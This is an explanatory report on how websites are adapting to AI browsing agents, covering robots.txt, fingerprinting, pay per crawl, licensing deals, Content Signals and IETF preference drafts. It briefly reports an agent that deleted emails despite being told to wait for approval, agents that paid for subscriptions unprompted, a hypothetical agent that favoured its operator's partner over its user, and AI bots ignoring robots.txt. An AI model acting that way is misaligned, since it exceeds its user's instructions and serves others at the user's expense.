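# How websites adapt when most of their visitors are AI agents acting for users

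## How websites handled automated visitors before AI agents

Both people and automated programs visit websites. For most of the web's history, these programs were tools such as search engine crawlers, price scrapers and spam bots, and hardly any worked for an individual reader. AI companies changed that with browsing agents, which are AI software that operates a web browser to carry out a task for a user. An agent can look for a flight, fill in the passenger's details and pay. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats OpenAI's January 2025 release of one such agent, Operator, as a turning point.

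Bots of all kinds made up 51% of web traffic in 2024, according to a count cited in *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a study of how to detect browsing agents. Some website owners block agents or charge them. Others ask agents to identify themselves, rebuild pages for them, or write content that steers them. The choice also affects how much users can see and control of what agents do in their name. Most of these responses grew out of tools that websites already had for dealing with crawlers and spam.

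### What a website learns from a visit

To load a page, a browser sends a request to the website's server, the computer that holds the page, and the server sends back a response. According to MDN's *Overview of HTTP*, a request has a method (GET to fetch something, POST to submit a form), the path of the page, the version of the protocol, and optional headers, which are short lines of extra information such as the visitor's preferred language. After receiving the page, the browser usually sends more requests for images, layout and scripts. Some of these go to other companies. In Google's example, a page about cats also loads a script from a separate analytics service.

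Every request comes from an IP address, the number the network uses to deliver the reply. A visitor cannot leave the address out, but can route traffic through an intermediary so that the site sees the intermediary's address instead. A site can often use the address to tell a home connection from a data centre, and few people browse from data centres.

A browser or bot identifies itself to a website in a header called the user-agent string. Web engineers have long used "user agent" for any tool that acts on a user's behalf, most often a browser. The string typically gives the browser, its version and the operating system. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, reminds developers that any program can send any string, so the string doesn't prove what sent the request. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses of its bots next to their user-agent strings, so a site can check where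 a request came from. If a request carries the name of OpenAI's crawler but comes from some other address, it is probably a fake.

On its own, a server treats each request as unrelated to earlier ones, so websites use cookies to link them. A cookie is a small piece of text that the server gives the browser, which sends it back with each later request. This keeps a user logged in and keeps items in a shopping basket from page to page. Software that has a user's login cookie therefore looks much like the user to the website.

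Scripts that run inside the page can collect far more information. They can measure the window, list installed fonts, time how fast the device draws a shape, and record each keystroke and mouse movement. Wang and colleagues used scripts on a website they had built for the purpose to derive 418 features of a visitor's browser and device and 50 of the visitor's behaviour.

Telling visitors apart by such traits is called fingerprinting. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, distinguishes passive fingerprinting, which uses only what the request contains, from active fingerprinting, which runs code on the visitor's device. A trait that splits all visitors into two equal halves carries one bit of information, and each further independent bit halves the remaining group. W3C's *Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications* (2025) says that some thirty bits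 would single out every individual; 33 bits distinguish about 8.6 billion cases, more than the number of people alive. Fingerprinting visitors to catch bots also gives a site a way to track people, who can delete a cookie but usually cannot reset a fingerprint and may never learn that a site took one.

### robots.txt, search engines and the defences behind them

In 1994, crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they find, were overwhelming Martijn Koster's website. He proposed that each site post a text file, robots.txt, to tell automated visitors which pages they may fetch. Search engines adopted the idea, and according to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, it served as an informal standard for over 20 years. In 2022, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, made it a proposed standard, RFC 9309.

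An airline might post this file:

```
User-agent: PriceBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /booking/
Allow: /booking/timetable
```

A crawler named PriceBot follows its own group of rules and stays off the whole site. Any other crawler follows the asterisk group, which keeps it out of the booking pages but lets it read the timetable, because the longest matching path takes precedence. If no group matches a crawler's name and the file has no asterisk group, no rules apply. Under the standard, a crawler may fetch anything if the server reports that the file does not exist, but must treat the whole site as off limits if the server breaks down.

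A robots.txt file does not block crawlers. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the text of the standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that these are "not a form of access authorization". The crawler picks its own name, reads the file and applies the rules to itself. Listing a private folder in robots.txt also reveals that the folder exists. For real control over access, the standard recommends passwords and other security measures.

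In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) judge that most scrapers (programs that extract data from pages) respected robots.txt before 2024 and still do. For AI bots specifically, however, Wang and colleagues cite studies in which some obeyed the file only under certain conditions and others ignored it.

Search engines had a commercial reason to treat publishers well. A search engine copied a publisher's pages into its index, showed searchers a link and a line or two of text, and sent some of them to the publisher's site, where they saw the advertisements that funded the pages. No general contract governed this exchange. A publisher could use robots.txt to keep the crawler out, but few wanted to lose the readers. Other crawlers brought no readers but did work that many people valued. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights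 group, cites web archives, comparison shopping, and investigations by journalists and researchers. The exchange with search engines depended on people clicking through, and a reader who gets the answer from an AI summary may never visit the source. For this reason, EFF calls many of publishers' present worries understandable, although it opposes new restrictions on crawling.

Websites used other defences against programs that ignored robots.txt. The simplest sign of automation was speed, since no person opens hundreds of pages a minute. Sites also checked IP reputation, a record of whether an address had sent spam or attacks before. CAPTCHAs set puzzles, such as reading warped letters or picking out photographs of buses, that people could solve and programs of the time mostly could not. Fingerprinting identified automated browsers by their odd settings or unnatural mouse movements. Wang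 and colleagues cite a study of 10,000 leading websites in which about 32% of the sites that blocked crawlers used browser fingerprinting. A few owners went to court instead, as eBay did in 2000 against a company that copied its auction listings.

Determined bot operators got through by rotating IP addresses, keeping their request rates low and imitating human movement. Still, Pattison and colleagues describe the detection methods of that period as effective. The system was tolerable partly because its mistakes did little harm. Paying customers seldom sent programs in their place, so a site could treat nearly all programs as unwelcome, apart from a short list of approved crawlers.

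### The four kinds of AI visitor

That shortcut fails once some of the programs belong to customers. Wang and colleagues sort AI bots into four kinds. A user might want to fly from Lisbon to Oslo on a Friday in March for less than €200, and an airline might sell such a flight.

| Kind of visitor | Names it may go by | What it does on the airline's site | When it comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawler: copies pages in bulk to train AI models | GPTBot, ClaudeBot | Copies the route pages and baggage rules along with the rest of the public site | Perhaps months earlier, on the AI company's schedule |
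| Search crawler: builds the index in which a chatbot looks for pages | OAI-SearchBot, Claude-SearchBot | Records that the airline has a page about flights to Oslo | Before the user asks anything |
| Assistant fetch: a single page request that a chatbot makes while answering a question | ChatGPT-User, Claude-User, Perplexity-User | Opens the baggage page because the user has asked what a suitcase costs | Moments after the question |
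| Browsing agent: operates a browser to carry out a task | Google-Agent, Claude-Agent, or no name of its own | Searches the Friday flights, chooses one, types in the passenger's name and pays | While the user's task is running |

Training and search crawlers don't visit on behalf of a particular user. They would visit an airline's site whether or not anyone wanted to fly to Oslo, and what they collect may serve any of the AI company's customers. If the airline blocks them, its dispute is with that company. An assistant fetch or a browsing agent comes because one person asked for something, so blocking it affects that person directly. Separate names let a site treat each kind of visitor differently. For instance, it can admit OpenAI's search crawler, to appear in ChatGPT's search results, and block the training crawler.

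AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt binds a visitor that a user has sent. Anthropic lets websites use the file to block Claude-User. Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore it because a user requested the page. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User. Its documentation used to say that the bot followed the file, and PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* dates the removal of that wording to December 9, 2025. Koster wrote the rules for programs that wander through a whole site, and fetching one page for one reader is closer to what a browser does. But an airline's website, for example, is still serving the page to a machine, and the reader may never see what surrounds the text.

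Browsing agents can fill in forms as well as read pages. Wang and colleagues had seven agents book a mock flight on their test site, which meant using date pickers, drop-down menus and text fields. All seven succeeded, typically within three minutes, though one took up to ten. An agent that runs in the user's own browser may also have access to what the browser holds, which *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) lists as login credentials, email, calendars and financial accounts. An agent that misreads a booking form can spend the user's money by mistake, which is more serious than a chatbot giving a wrong answer about baggage.

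### When an agent is accountable to its user

A person who books the flight by hand sees each page, makes each choice and knows who pressed the button. Delegation takes all of that away unless something puts it back. Lawyers have worked on this problem for centuries under the heading of agency law, the rules for one person (the agent) who acts on behalf of another (the principal), and W3C has recently described similar duties for software. Four tests draw on both:

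1. The user can see what the agent was shown and what it did.
2. The agent stays within the user's instructions.
3. The agent serves the user's interest, and not that of the website or of the operator, the company or person that runs the agent.
4. Someone identifiable answers for harm.

Visibility comes first because the user can check little else without it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that agency law requires agents to pass on to their principals the information they gain in the course of their work. W3C's *User Agents* (2026), a note by W3C's architecture group that neither W3C nor its members have endorsed, counts generative AI systems that act on websites as user agents, alongside browsers. It likewise says that users should get "meaningful visibility" into sources, actions and outcomes when they cannot readily observe what was done for them. A receipt for the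 Oslo flight would not be enough, because the user would also need to know which fares the airline showed the agent and whether a paid extra was already ticked when the form loaded.

It is hard for an agent to stay within instructions that don't spell everything out. Agency law fills the gaps with implied authority, which covers whatever the agent can reasonably take to be part of the job. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine someone who sends an assistant to post a document overnight for at most $100. The assistant may choose a $95 courier over a $75 one if it is more reliable, but may not spend $150. Riedl and Desai also cite a shopping bot that got this wrong by paying $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including fees and taxes. Explicit limits also do little if the agent can ignore them. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a security researcher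 at Meta who reported in February 2026 that her agent had deleted emails after she told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval.

An agent can obey its instructions and still be disloyal to its user. Riedl and Desai give the example of a user who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 but buys it from another seller at $450 because its operator has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within budget, and the user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that disclosing such deals would be enough, because the user does not see the options the agent passed over. W3C does not object to operators earning money, provided that the user's interests come before those of the operator and anyone else. A website can also steer the agent away from the user's interests through the wording and layout of its pages. Loyalty to the user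 does not extend to breaking the law, which a user cannot authorise an agent to do.

The comparison with human agents is weakest on liability. The human assistant who spent $150 on postage would owe the extra $50, but an AI agent has no assets and no legal personality. Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing about US law, think courts are unlikely to extend the agent's duty of loyalty to developers and deployers unless legislators or regulators impose it. Kolt adds that the usual remedies, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. The four tests are therefore a standard for agents to meet and only partly describe the law. Even where a company ought to pay, someone has to trace the harm to it. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent now typically uses credentials its user has shared, so a bank or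 shop sees only the user, and a court may find no record of whose software acted.

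## How AI visitors cut the income of ad-funded sites, and the attempts to charge them

Free-to-read websites mostly earn their money from advertising. Advertisers pay for each impression (one display of an ad) or each click. Either way, they pay to reach people who might buy something, and they do not want to pay for programs that are only collecting text.

The program often does not load the ad. Ads usually come from other companies' servers, and a browser fetches them by running scripts in the page. A chatbot that opens an article to answer a question can take the text and skip the rest. In October 2026, 72.9% of AI bots' requests on Cloudflare's network were for HTML, the code that holds a page's text and structure, and 4.9% were for scripts, according to SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026). Browsing agents operate a full browser, so they load ads, but the user may never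 see them.

When an AI agent visits in place of a person, the site loses ad income but still pays to serve the page. The Media Copilot's *What publishers should get from AI besides money* (2026) points out that human visits also gave sites a chance to sell subscriptions and to learn what readers want.

In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a site could advertise to the agents instead, using a copy of a news site filled with banners, videos and paywalls. They gave ten tasks to OpenAI's Operator and to agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents ignored purely visual appeals and clicked banners only when the ad also carried machine-readable text, such as a labelled button. When entering a prize draw required a purchase, the agents running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet subscribed in every trial. Today's models are far more capable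 and may behave differently, but the trials show why agents' clicks are a poor replacement for human ones. Advertisers learn little from them about what the user wants, and they can cost the user money.

Sites that sell ads also have to filter out ad impressions generated by agents before they charge advertisers. In its 2025 lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, Amazon complained about having to do this.

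### Fewer visits, then licences and lawsuits

So far, agents that load pages without looking at the ads are a smaller problem for publishers than readers who never arrive. A 2025 Pew Research Center study, cited in Conroy's *Making AI search smarter*, found that people clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time when Google showed an AI summary, about half as often as when it showed none. They clicked a link inside the summary 1% of the time. Google may show summaries mainly for questions that a few sentences can answer, which could explain some of the difference between searches with and without them. Chatbots send even fewer readers to the original sources. Only 4% of their users say they always or often click through to the original news source, compared with 19% for search, according to Reuters Institute figures in Arc XP's *Publishers Are Losing Their Readers to AI* (2026), a press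 release for a product that answers readers' questions on the publisher's own site.

Over two years, visits from search engines fell by 60% at small publishers, 47% at medium-sized ones and 22% at large ones, according to data from the audience-measurement company Chartbeat in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). These figures do not separate the effect of AI answers from other causes, such as changes in how search engines rank pages.

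Large publishers began to respond in 2023, some by selling licences and others by suing. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI that July, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December. One researcher had logged 99 licensing agreements by September 2026. Early agreements often covered training, but The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that this is becoming less common. Publishers increasingly sell the right to use current articles in answers instead.

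OpenAI's licensing agreement with News Corp is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, according to Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, calls that deal good business for News Corp but an exception that misleads everyone else. He says in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that anyone who expects licensing to save publishers is "absolutely kidding themselves". Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, writes that the big agreements appear to be slowing down.

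Licensing deals do not restore publishers' lost traffic. Publishers with deals at first received many more clicks from AI products than those without, but Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) reports that this advantage had nearly disappeared by the end of 2025, while click-through rates from AI systems fell sixfold. Local newspapers and publishers in languages other than English are largely missing from the licensing market. Few AI companies would negotiate with them individually, and most of these publishers could not afford to sue.

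### Cloudflare blocks AI crawlers by default

On July 1, 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers by default on all domains newly joining its network. More than a fifth of the web uses that network, so its default settings affect many sites whose owners never think about crawlers. Unlike robots.txt, the block does not depend on the crawler's cooperation, but it works only on crawlers that Cloudflare recognises. On the same day, Cloudflare announced pay per crawl, a way for sites to charge AI companies for each page they fetch.

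A year later, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear declared in Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* that a market for content had emerged. Cloudflare, which sells the blocking and charging tools the report recommends, argues that blocking made content scarce, which gave publishers the leverage to get better deals. The evidence for this is thin. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements since 2023, but some of the best known came well before the default block. They do not compare publishers that blocked with publishers that didn't, and they concede that licensing is "unlikely to fully replace" the lost income.

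Few sites can risk blocking Google's crawler. Unlike most leading AI companies, Google uses the same crawler for search and AI, and Weiss and colleagues put its share of referral traffic at about 88%. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from September 15 Cloudflare would treat a crawler with several purposes according to all of them. Under that rule, a site that refused AI training would also have blocked Googlebot, and might have dropped out of Google's search results.

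Cloudflare withdrew that plan in September. According to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, and under 1% refuse search. A site's refusal of training now becomes a robots.txt rule for these mixed crawlers, and Microsoft's Bing plans to honour that rule from early 2027. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the change as a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Publishers therefore again rely on the operators of the crawlers that matter most to them to honour a refusal.

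The second part of the July announcement concerns users more directly. Lee and Becker set out a default under which new domains would block agents (both assistant fetches and browsing agents) as well as training crawlers on every page that displays ads. They reason that an ad shows the owner meant a person to see the page. Under this default, a user could get an answer drawn only from the pages that stayed open. Unless the agent reports each refusal, the user cannot tell that the best source is missing.

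Blocking AI crawlers can also reduce a site's readership. Researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School found that publishers who blocked them lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land's *Crawl-to-referral ratio*. The loss appeared in a panel that tracks people's browsing, so fewer bot visits can't fully explain it. The researchers attribute it mainly to readers seeing the publisher's name less often in AI answers, and less to lost clicks on links. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated that large publishers lost 23% of monthly visits, which suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the method.

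### How many pages a crawler takes for each visitor it sends

The most quoted figure in these disputes is the crawl-to-refer ratio, the number of pages an AI company's bots fetch for each visitor its products send back. Cloudflare calculates it by dividing the number of HTML pages requested by all of the company's bots by the number of page requests whose Referer header lists one of the company's sites. Browsers use this header to identify the page a click came from.

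Cloudflare publishes the ratios on Radar, its public statistics site. SEOmator, which makes software for search optimisation, collected these monthly figures from it:

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Mistral | 22 | 29,943 | No referrals counted |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

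In October, Microsoft crawled 39 pages for every visitor it referred. Anthropic's ratio had already fallen from about 286,000 in January 2025 to 38,000 that July, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*. It kept falling as Claude began to show more links that people click. Perplexity's ratio rose as its crawler's share of AI bot requests grew from 0.18% in June 2026 to 2.57% in October and its referrals did not keep pace.

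The October increase in OpenAI's ratio is mostly a measurement error. ChatGPT adds a tag to the links it shows, so SEOmator could count tagged visits to its own site with or without a Referer header. The share of those visits with a header fell from about half to almost none within two weeks, while visits from ChatGPT rose 48% from September to October. Cloudflare relies on the header, so it missed most visits from ChatGPT. Phone apps often omit the header too, so the published ratios are best read as upper limits.

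The ratio also combines visitors that do different things. Much of the fetching is by training crawlers, which were never meant to refer people to sites, so the figure is little help to a site owner deciding whether to admit a browsing agent. It also leaves out sales, subscriptions and readers who remember a name from an AI answer and visit later. Cloudflare, which sells publishers a remedy, has therefore chosen a measure that shows the exchange at its worst for them.

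### How an agent pays for a page

Every reply from a web server begins with a status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a missing page. The web's engineers set aside code 402, "Payment Required", in the 1990s but never settled how anyone would pay. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) put the code to use. A paid request goes like this:

1. The crawler asks for a page and identifies its operator, so that Cloudflare knows whom to bill.
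2. The server withholds the page and answers with code 402 and a price, for example $0.002.
3. The crawler's software compares the price with the limit its operator has set. It either gives up or repeats the request with an agreement to pay.
4. The server answers with code 200 and the page.
5. Cloudflare bills the AI company and passes the money to the publisher, minus a share that it does not disclose.

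A crawler can skip the first refusal by offering to pay from the start, as *The end of ‘AI scraping free-for-all’?* explains. Since August 2025, publishers have also been able to put licensing instructions in the 402 reply, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations*.

The publisher can match each charge to a request in its own logs, so it does not have to trust the AI company's count. But the fee covers only the fetch, so an AI company that keeps a copy of the page pays once, however many answers it draws from it. Conroy, writing for Cloudflare, likewise objects that one page may supply thousands of answers after a single crawl, while a crawler fetches another page repeatedly and never uses it.

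In July 2026, Cloudflare therefore began to change pay per crawl into what it calls pay per use, an effort Conroy describes as an experiment. In one trial, the search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its results. In another, agents using You.com buy a single piece of premium content when they need it.

Pay per crawl requires an account with Cloudflare. x402, an open protocol named after the status code, builds payment into the exchange between agent and server. The server sends a 402 reply with the price and where to send the money. The agent's wallet, software that holds funds and can sign payments, attaches a signed payment to a second request, and the server checks the payment before releasing the page. Payments are typically in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Amazon Web Services offers per-request charging of this kind, and Cloudflare publishes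 free software for handling x402 payments. Because no prior contract is needed, an agent could pay a site that the agent's operator has never heard of.

A wallet could help users supervise their agents. A user who owns the wallet can set a spending limit for each task and afterwards see which pages the agent bought. If the operator owns it, the operator has that record and the user may not see any of it.

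Publishers that do not want to build their own system for charging bots can use a marketplace that connects them with bot operators. TollBit, a US start-up, redirects AI bots from a publisher's pages to a paywall where their operators can pay for access. It also converts the pages into plain text that language models can process more cheaply. Akamai, a large competitor of Cloudflare, announced in *No Free Crawls* (September 2025) that its customers could charge bots through TollBit or through Skyfire, which provides payments for AI agents.

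### What publishers have earned

Cloudflare has given no payout figures for pay per crawl, even in its report after the first year, and the service was still in closed beta in November 2026. Prebid, which develops widely used ad-auction software, noted that month that Cloudflare had not named any crawler that pays. The lowest price a site can set is $0.001 a page. Rijo calculates that a million paid fetches at that price would bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its share.

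TollBit has released more figures, though they come from its own chief executive. In Digiday's *The Washington Post’s Arc XP adds TollBit to help publishers make money*, he says that nearly 20% of almost 7,000 sites have earned something, from hundreds of dollars to tens of thousands a month. He gives no median, so the typical earner may be close to the bottom of that range. His co-founder told Tobitt (2026), in *Publishers urged to embrace future where bot readers provide majority of revenue*, that the money publishers earn would not "make their year". Both founders still expect bots to become publishers' main source of income, and TollBit's business depends on that forecast.

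In a pilot programme, Google pays some publishers if it judges that their content contributed "significantly" to an AI answer. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that participants see a monthly sum on their dashboard but no detailed account of how Google calculated it. Publishers therefore cannot verify the sum, whereas they can check a charge per crawl against their own logs.

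Collective licensing, in which one body sells rights for many publishers, may suit smaller publishers better. In November 2026, Yahoo became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026). The scheme pays for content used in AI search.

### What a fair price per page would be

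How much would a site have to charge an agent to be no worse off? A simple formula for the break-even price is

p = s × r + c

where s is the share of agent reads that replace a human visit, r is the site's income from one human visit, and c is the cost of serving the page. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a site earns one cent per human visit, serving a page costs a twentieth of a cent, and 40% of agent reads replace a visit. Then p = 0.4 × $0.01 + $0.0005 = $0.0045, a little under half a cent.

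| Share of agent reads that replace a visit (s) | Break-even price (p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.0005 |
| 0.05 | $0.0010 |
| 0.2 | $0.0025 |
| 0.4 | $0.0045 |
| 0.8 | $0.0085 |

Each increase of 0.1 in s, the share of agent reads that replace a visit, adds a tenth of a cent to the loss per read. Cloudflare's minimum price would cover this imaginary site's loss only if at most 5% of agent reads replaced a visit. Stored copies raise the break-even price far more. If an AI company fetches the page once and uses it in 1,000 answers, 40% of which replace a visit, the site loses $4 and would have to charge about that much for the single fetch.

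Nobody can observe s directly. A site's logs record that an agent came, but not whether its user would otherwise have visited. An agent may open twenty pages for a question on which a person would have opened two, so most of its reads replace no human page view. Publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost traffic, which suggests that some reads may even bring visitors.

A site could try to measure s by turning agents away from a random selection of its pages and counting the human visits. But a refused agent can read another site instead, and its user still does not visit. The experiment would then show how many visits a block wins back, which may be far fewer than the site has lost since people began to use agents. A publisher would cite the total loss in a claim for compensation, but should use the number of visits won back to set the lowest price it accepts from an agent that can go elsewhere.

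### Shops can gain where publishers lose

A newspaper's product is the page itself, from which an agent takes what it needs, while a shop's page exists to sell something else. If an agent buys a flight, the airline receives the fare whether or not a person saw the page. If one agent visit in 100 leads to a sale with a $5 profit, each visit is worth five cents on average, about eleven times the publisher's break-even price in the earlier illustration. Such a shop would be foolish to charge agents for entry, and many shops are instead rebuilding their checkouts for them.

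The available data fit this picture but do not prove it. Visits to US retail sites from AI services rose by 393% in a year, according to Adobe figures for the first quarter of 2026 in Digital Applied's *AI Crawler & Bot Traffic 2026* (2026). The growth rate does not measure the initial number of visits, or how many of these visitors bought something they would not have bought anyway.

Shops could also lose income, since many earn money from sponsored listings and from extras that people add on the way to the checkout. TollBit's chief executive argues that shops face "the same problem that publishers face", because an agent comes between them and their customers. This applies most to shops that, like Amazon, sell advertising as well as goods.

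### Who pays for the page, and which pages agents choose

Under pay per crawl, the AI company pays. It may pass the cost on through subscriptions, or absorb it and look for savings. At the illustrative price of $0.0045 per page, an answer that draws on 20 pages costs nine cents. A user who asks ten such questions a day would cost the company $27 a month in page fees, which gives it a strong reason to have its agents read less.

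In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent should owe whatever its user would owe, and they reject a fee on every query. An agent could read a newspaper under its user's subscription, and it would read free pages without charge, up to a rate limit. The rule is easy to apply to subscriptions, but an ad-funded site earns its income when users see the ads, which an agent cannot do for them. A rate limit protects the site's servers but does not replace that income.

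Fees per page could also push agents towards cheap sources. An agent sees an article's price before it can judge the quality. If one site charges two cents for an investigation and another offers a rewritten version free, an operator that charges its users a flat monthly fee saves money each time its agent takes the free version. This is an inference from incentives, not an observed effect, and other incentives work against it. TollBit's founders say AI companies pay more for articles they cannot replace, including local news and specialist trade reporting, and less for the tenth article on the same political story.

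Licences may also influence which articles an agent chooses. An operator that has paid one publisher a flat fee can use that publisher's articles at no further cost, which gives it a reason to prefer them to a better article from a publisher that charges by the page. The user is in the same position as the shopper whose agent bought from its operator's business partner. To notice this bias, the user would need a record of the pages the agent found but skipped because of the price.

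## Machine-readable permissions after robots.txt

A newspaper may want search engines to list its articles but not want chatbots to answer questions with them. It cannot express that in robots.txt, because the file's rules specify which paths a named visitor may fetch, not what the visitor may do with the pages. Since 2025, companies and standards groups have tried to add permitted uses to the file, but their proposals deal more clearly with AI training than with agents. A site still has no settled way to admit an agent doing a task for one user while refusing a company that collects pages for its answers.

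### What a robots.txt rule leaves out

Site owners can use crawler names to set permissions by purpose only if each crawler has a single purpose, and Google's has several. Owners also have to know every name in advance, which *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) lists as one of the protocol's drawbacks. A browsing agent that uses an ordinary browser's user-agent string has no name of its own to list.

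Path rules don't distinguish bulk crawlers from customers' agents either. If an airline disallows its fare pages, the rule applies to both a competitor copying every fare and an agent checking one flight for a passenger. Some sites add a crawl-delay line, which sets a minimum pause between page requests. This would slow bulk copying without turning visitors away, but crawl-delay is not part of the official standard.

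Site owners have relied on robots.txt anyway. In April 2023, almost none of the text in major AI training collections came from sites that used the file to restrict AI crawlers. A year later, over 5% of the text did, as did more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposed protocol for consent and payment. OpenAI's GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often disallow and also the one they most often explicitly allow. *terms.txt* treats this as a sign that sites are using robots.txt in place of a negotiation, which the file cannot support.

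### Content Signals and Really Simple Licensing

In September 2025, Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, which add a line about purposes to robots.txt. A newspaper might post this file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

The first two lines disallow GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User, which the asterisk covers along with every other visitor. For these visitors, `search=yes` permits building a search index and showing links and short extracts. `ai-input=no` refuses the use of articles to generate AI answers, and `ai-train=no` refuses their use in training. The last line allows these visitors to fetch any page, so the newspaper relies on them to respect its wishes after they have the text.

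A site can also leave out a signal to express no preference, according to Technology Decisions' *Cloudflare gives creators new tool to control use of their content*. When Content Signals launched, more than 3.8 million domains already used Cloudflare's managed robots.txt service to refuse AI training. IPTC's *robots.txt*, a survey by the news industry's standards body, found the Content Signals line on only 21 of 502 publishers' sites. Norway's Dagbladet refuses both AI uses, but Brújula Digital in Bolivia and De Ware Tijd in Suriname refuse only training and leave out `ai-input`, so they have expressed no view on chatbots that open their articles to answer a question.

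Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of publishers and technology companies launched in the same month, lets sites set conditions as well as allow or refuse access. A line in robots.txt points to a separate licence file, which lists the uses the site permits and what it requires in return, such as attribution, a subscription, or a fee for each crawl or each time an AI answer draws on the page. An agent could read those terms before deciding whether to continue. But like pay per crawl, RSL brings in money only if the agent's operator agrees to pay or something else blocks the agent.

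### The IETF's search for a common vocabulary

With several competing sets of labels, each operator would choose which ones its software reads. The IETF, which published the robots.txt standard, set up its AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) in January 2025 to agree on a single set. The group is writing a vocabulary of uses and a second document on how to attach preferences to content. A site could put its preferences in robots.txt or, according to a message on the IETF mailing list, in an HTTP header called Content-Usage sent with a page.

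| Version of the vocabulary | Date | Main categories | Does it cover AI answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03 | September 2025 | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, search | Only through the catch-all first category |
| 04 | October 2025 | Foundation model production, AI output, search | Yes |
| 05 | December 2025 | Foundation model production, search | No |
| 06 | April 2026 | AI model training, search | No |
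| 07 | August 2026 | AI model training, search | No |
| 08 | September 2026 | AI training, AI use, search | Yes, unless the user directly provides the content |

AI answers were contentious from the start. Before version 03, the editors had kept a broad category for material that a finished AI system reads, although Open Future (2026), the digital-policy organisation where one of them works, describes the positions on it as irreconcilable. Version 03 no longer included the category. When the group asked for final comments in September 2025, it received objections to the whole approach. According to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the main objection was that AI is a technique, not a purpose. On this view, refusing "AI" is like refusing the programming language Python, whereas a publisher cares whether readers get a summary instead of the article.

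The group met in Zürich that October and tried to define uses by their results. "AI output" covered anything an AI system generated from a page and presented to its clients, and "search" covered results that linked to the page and quoted it word for word. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) records that participants disagreed about what people mean by "search" and used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder. They also could not agree on whether "AI output" should include output sent to other software, which is how an agent would often receive it.

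By December, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) had dropped the AI output category. The chair, Mark Nottingham, told an IETF meeting in March 2026 that the category had seemed promising in Zürich but had since drawn criticism, and that the group had removed many contentious terms. Some participants objected on principle. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), one argued that controlling how people use published information conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web.

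Search was also contentious, because search engines train models on the pages they index, and a site that refused all training might disappear from the results. In the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026), a participant pointed out that search without AI no longer exists and that only the form of the results differs. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), which an AI system generated, lists search provisions among the terms removed by March, but every version since has kept a search category. That category now permits AI processing and training inside a search service if the service links to its sources and does not use the pages to generate summaries.

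From December 2025 to September 2026, a site using the draft vocabulary could refuse training and accept search, but could not state a preference about agents that read pages for users. EDRLab, which works on digital publishing, wondered why the group spent so much time on search while leaving aside these agents, which EDRLab considered more important.

### What version 08 means for agents

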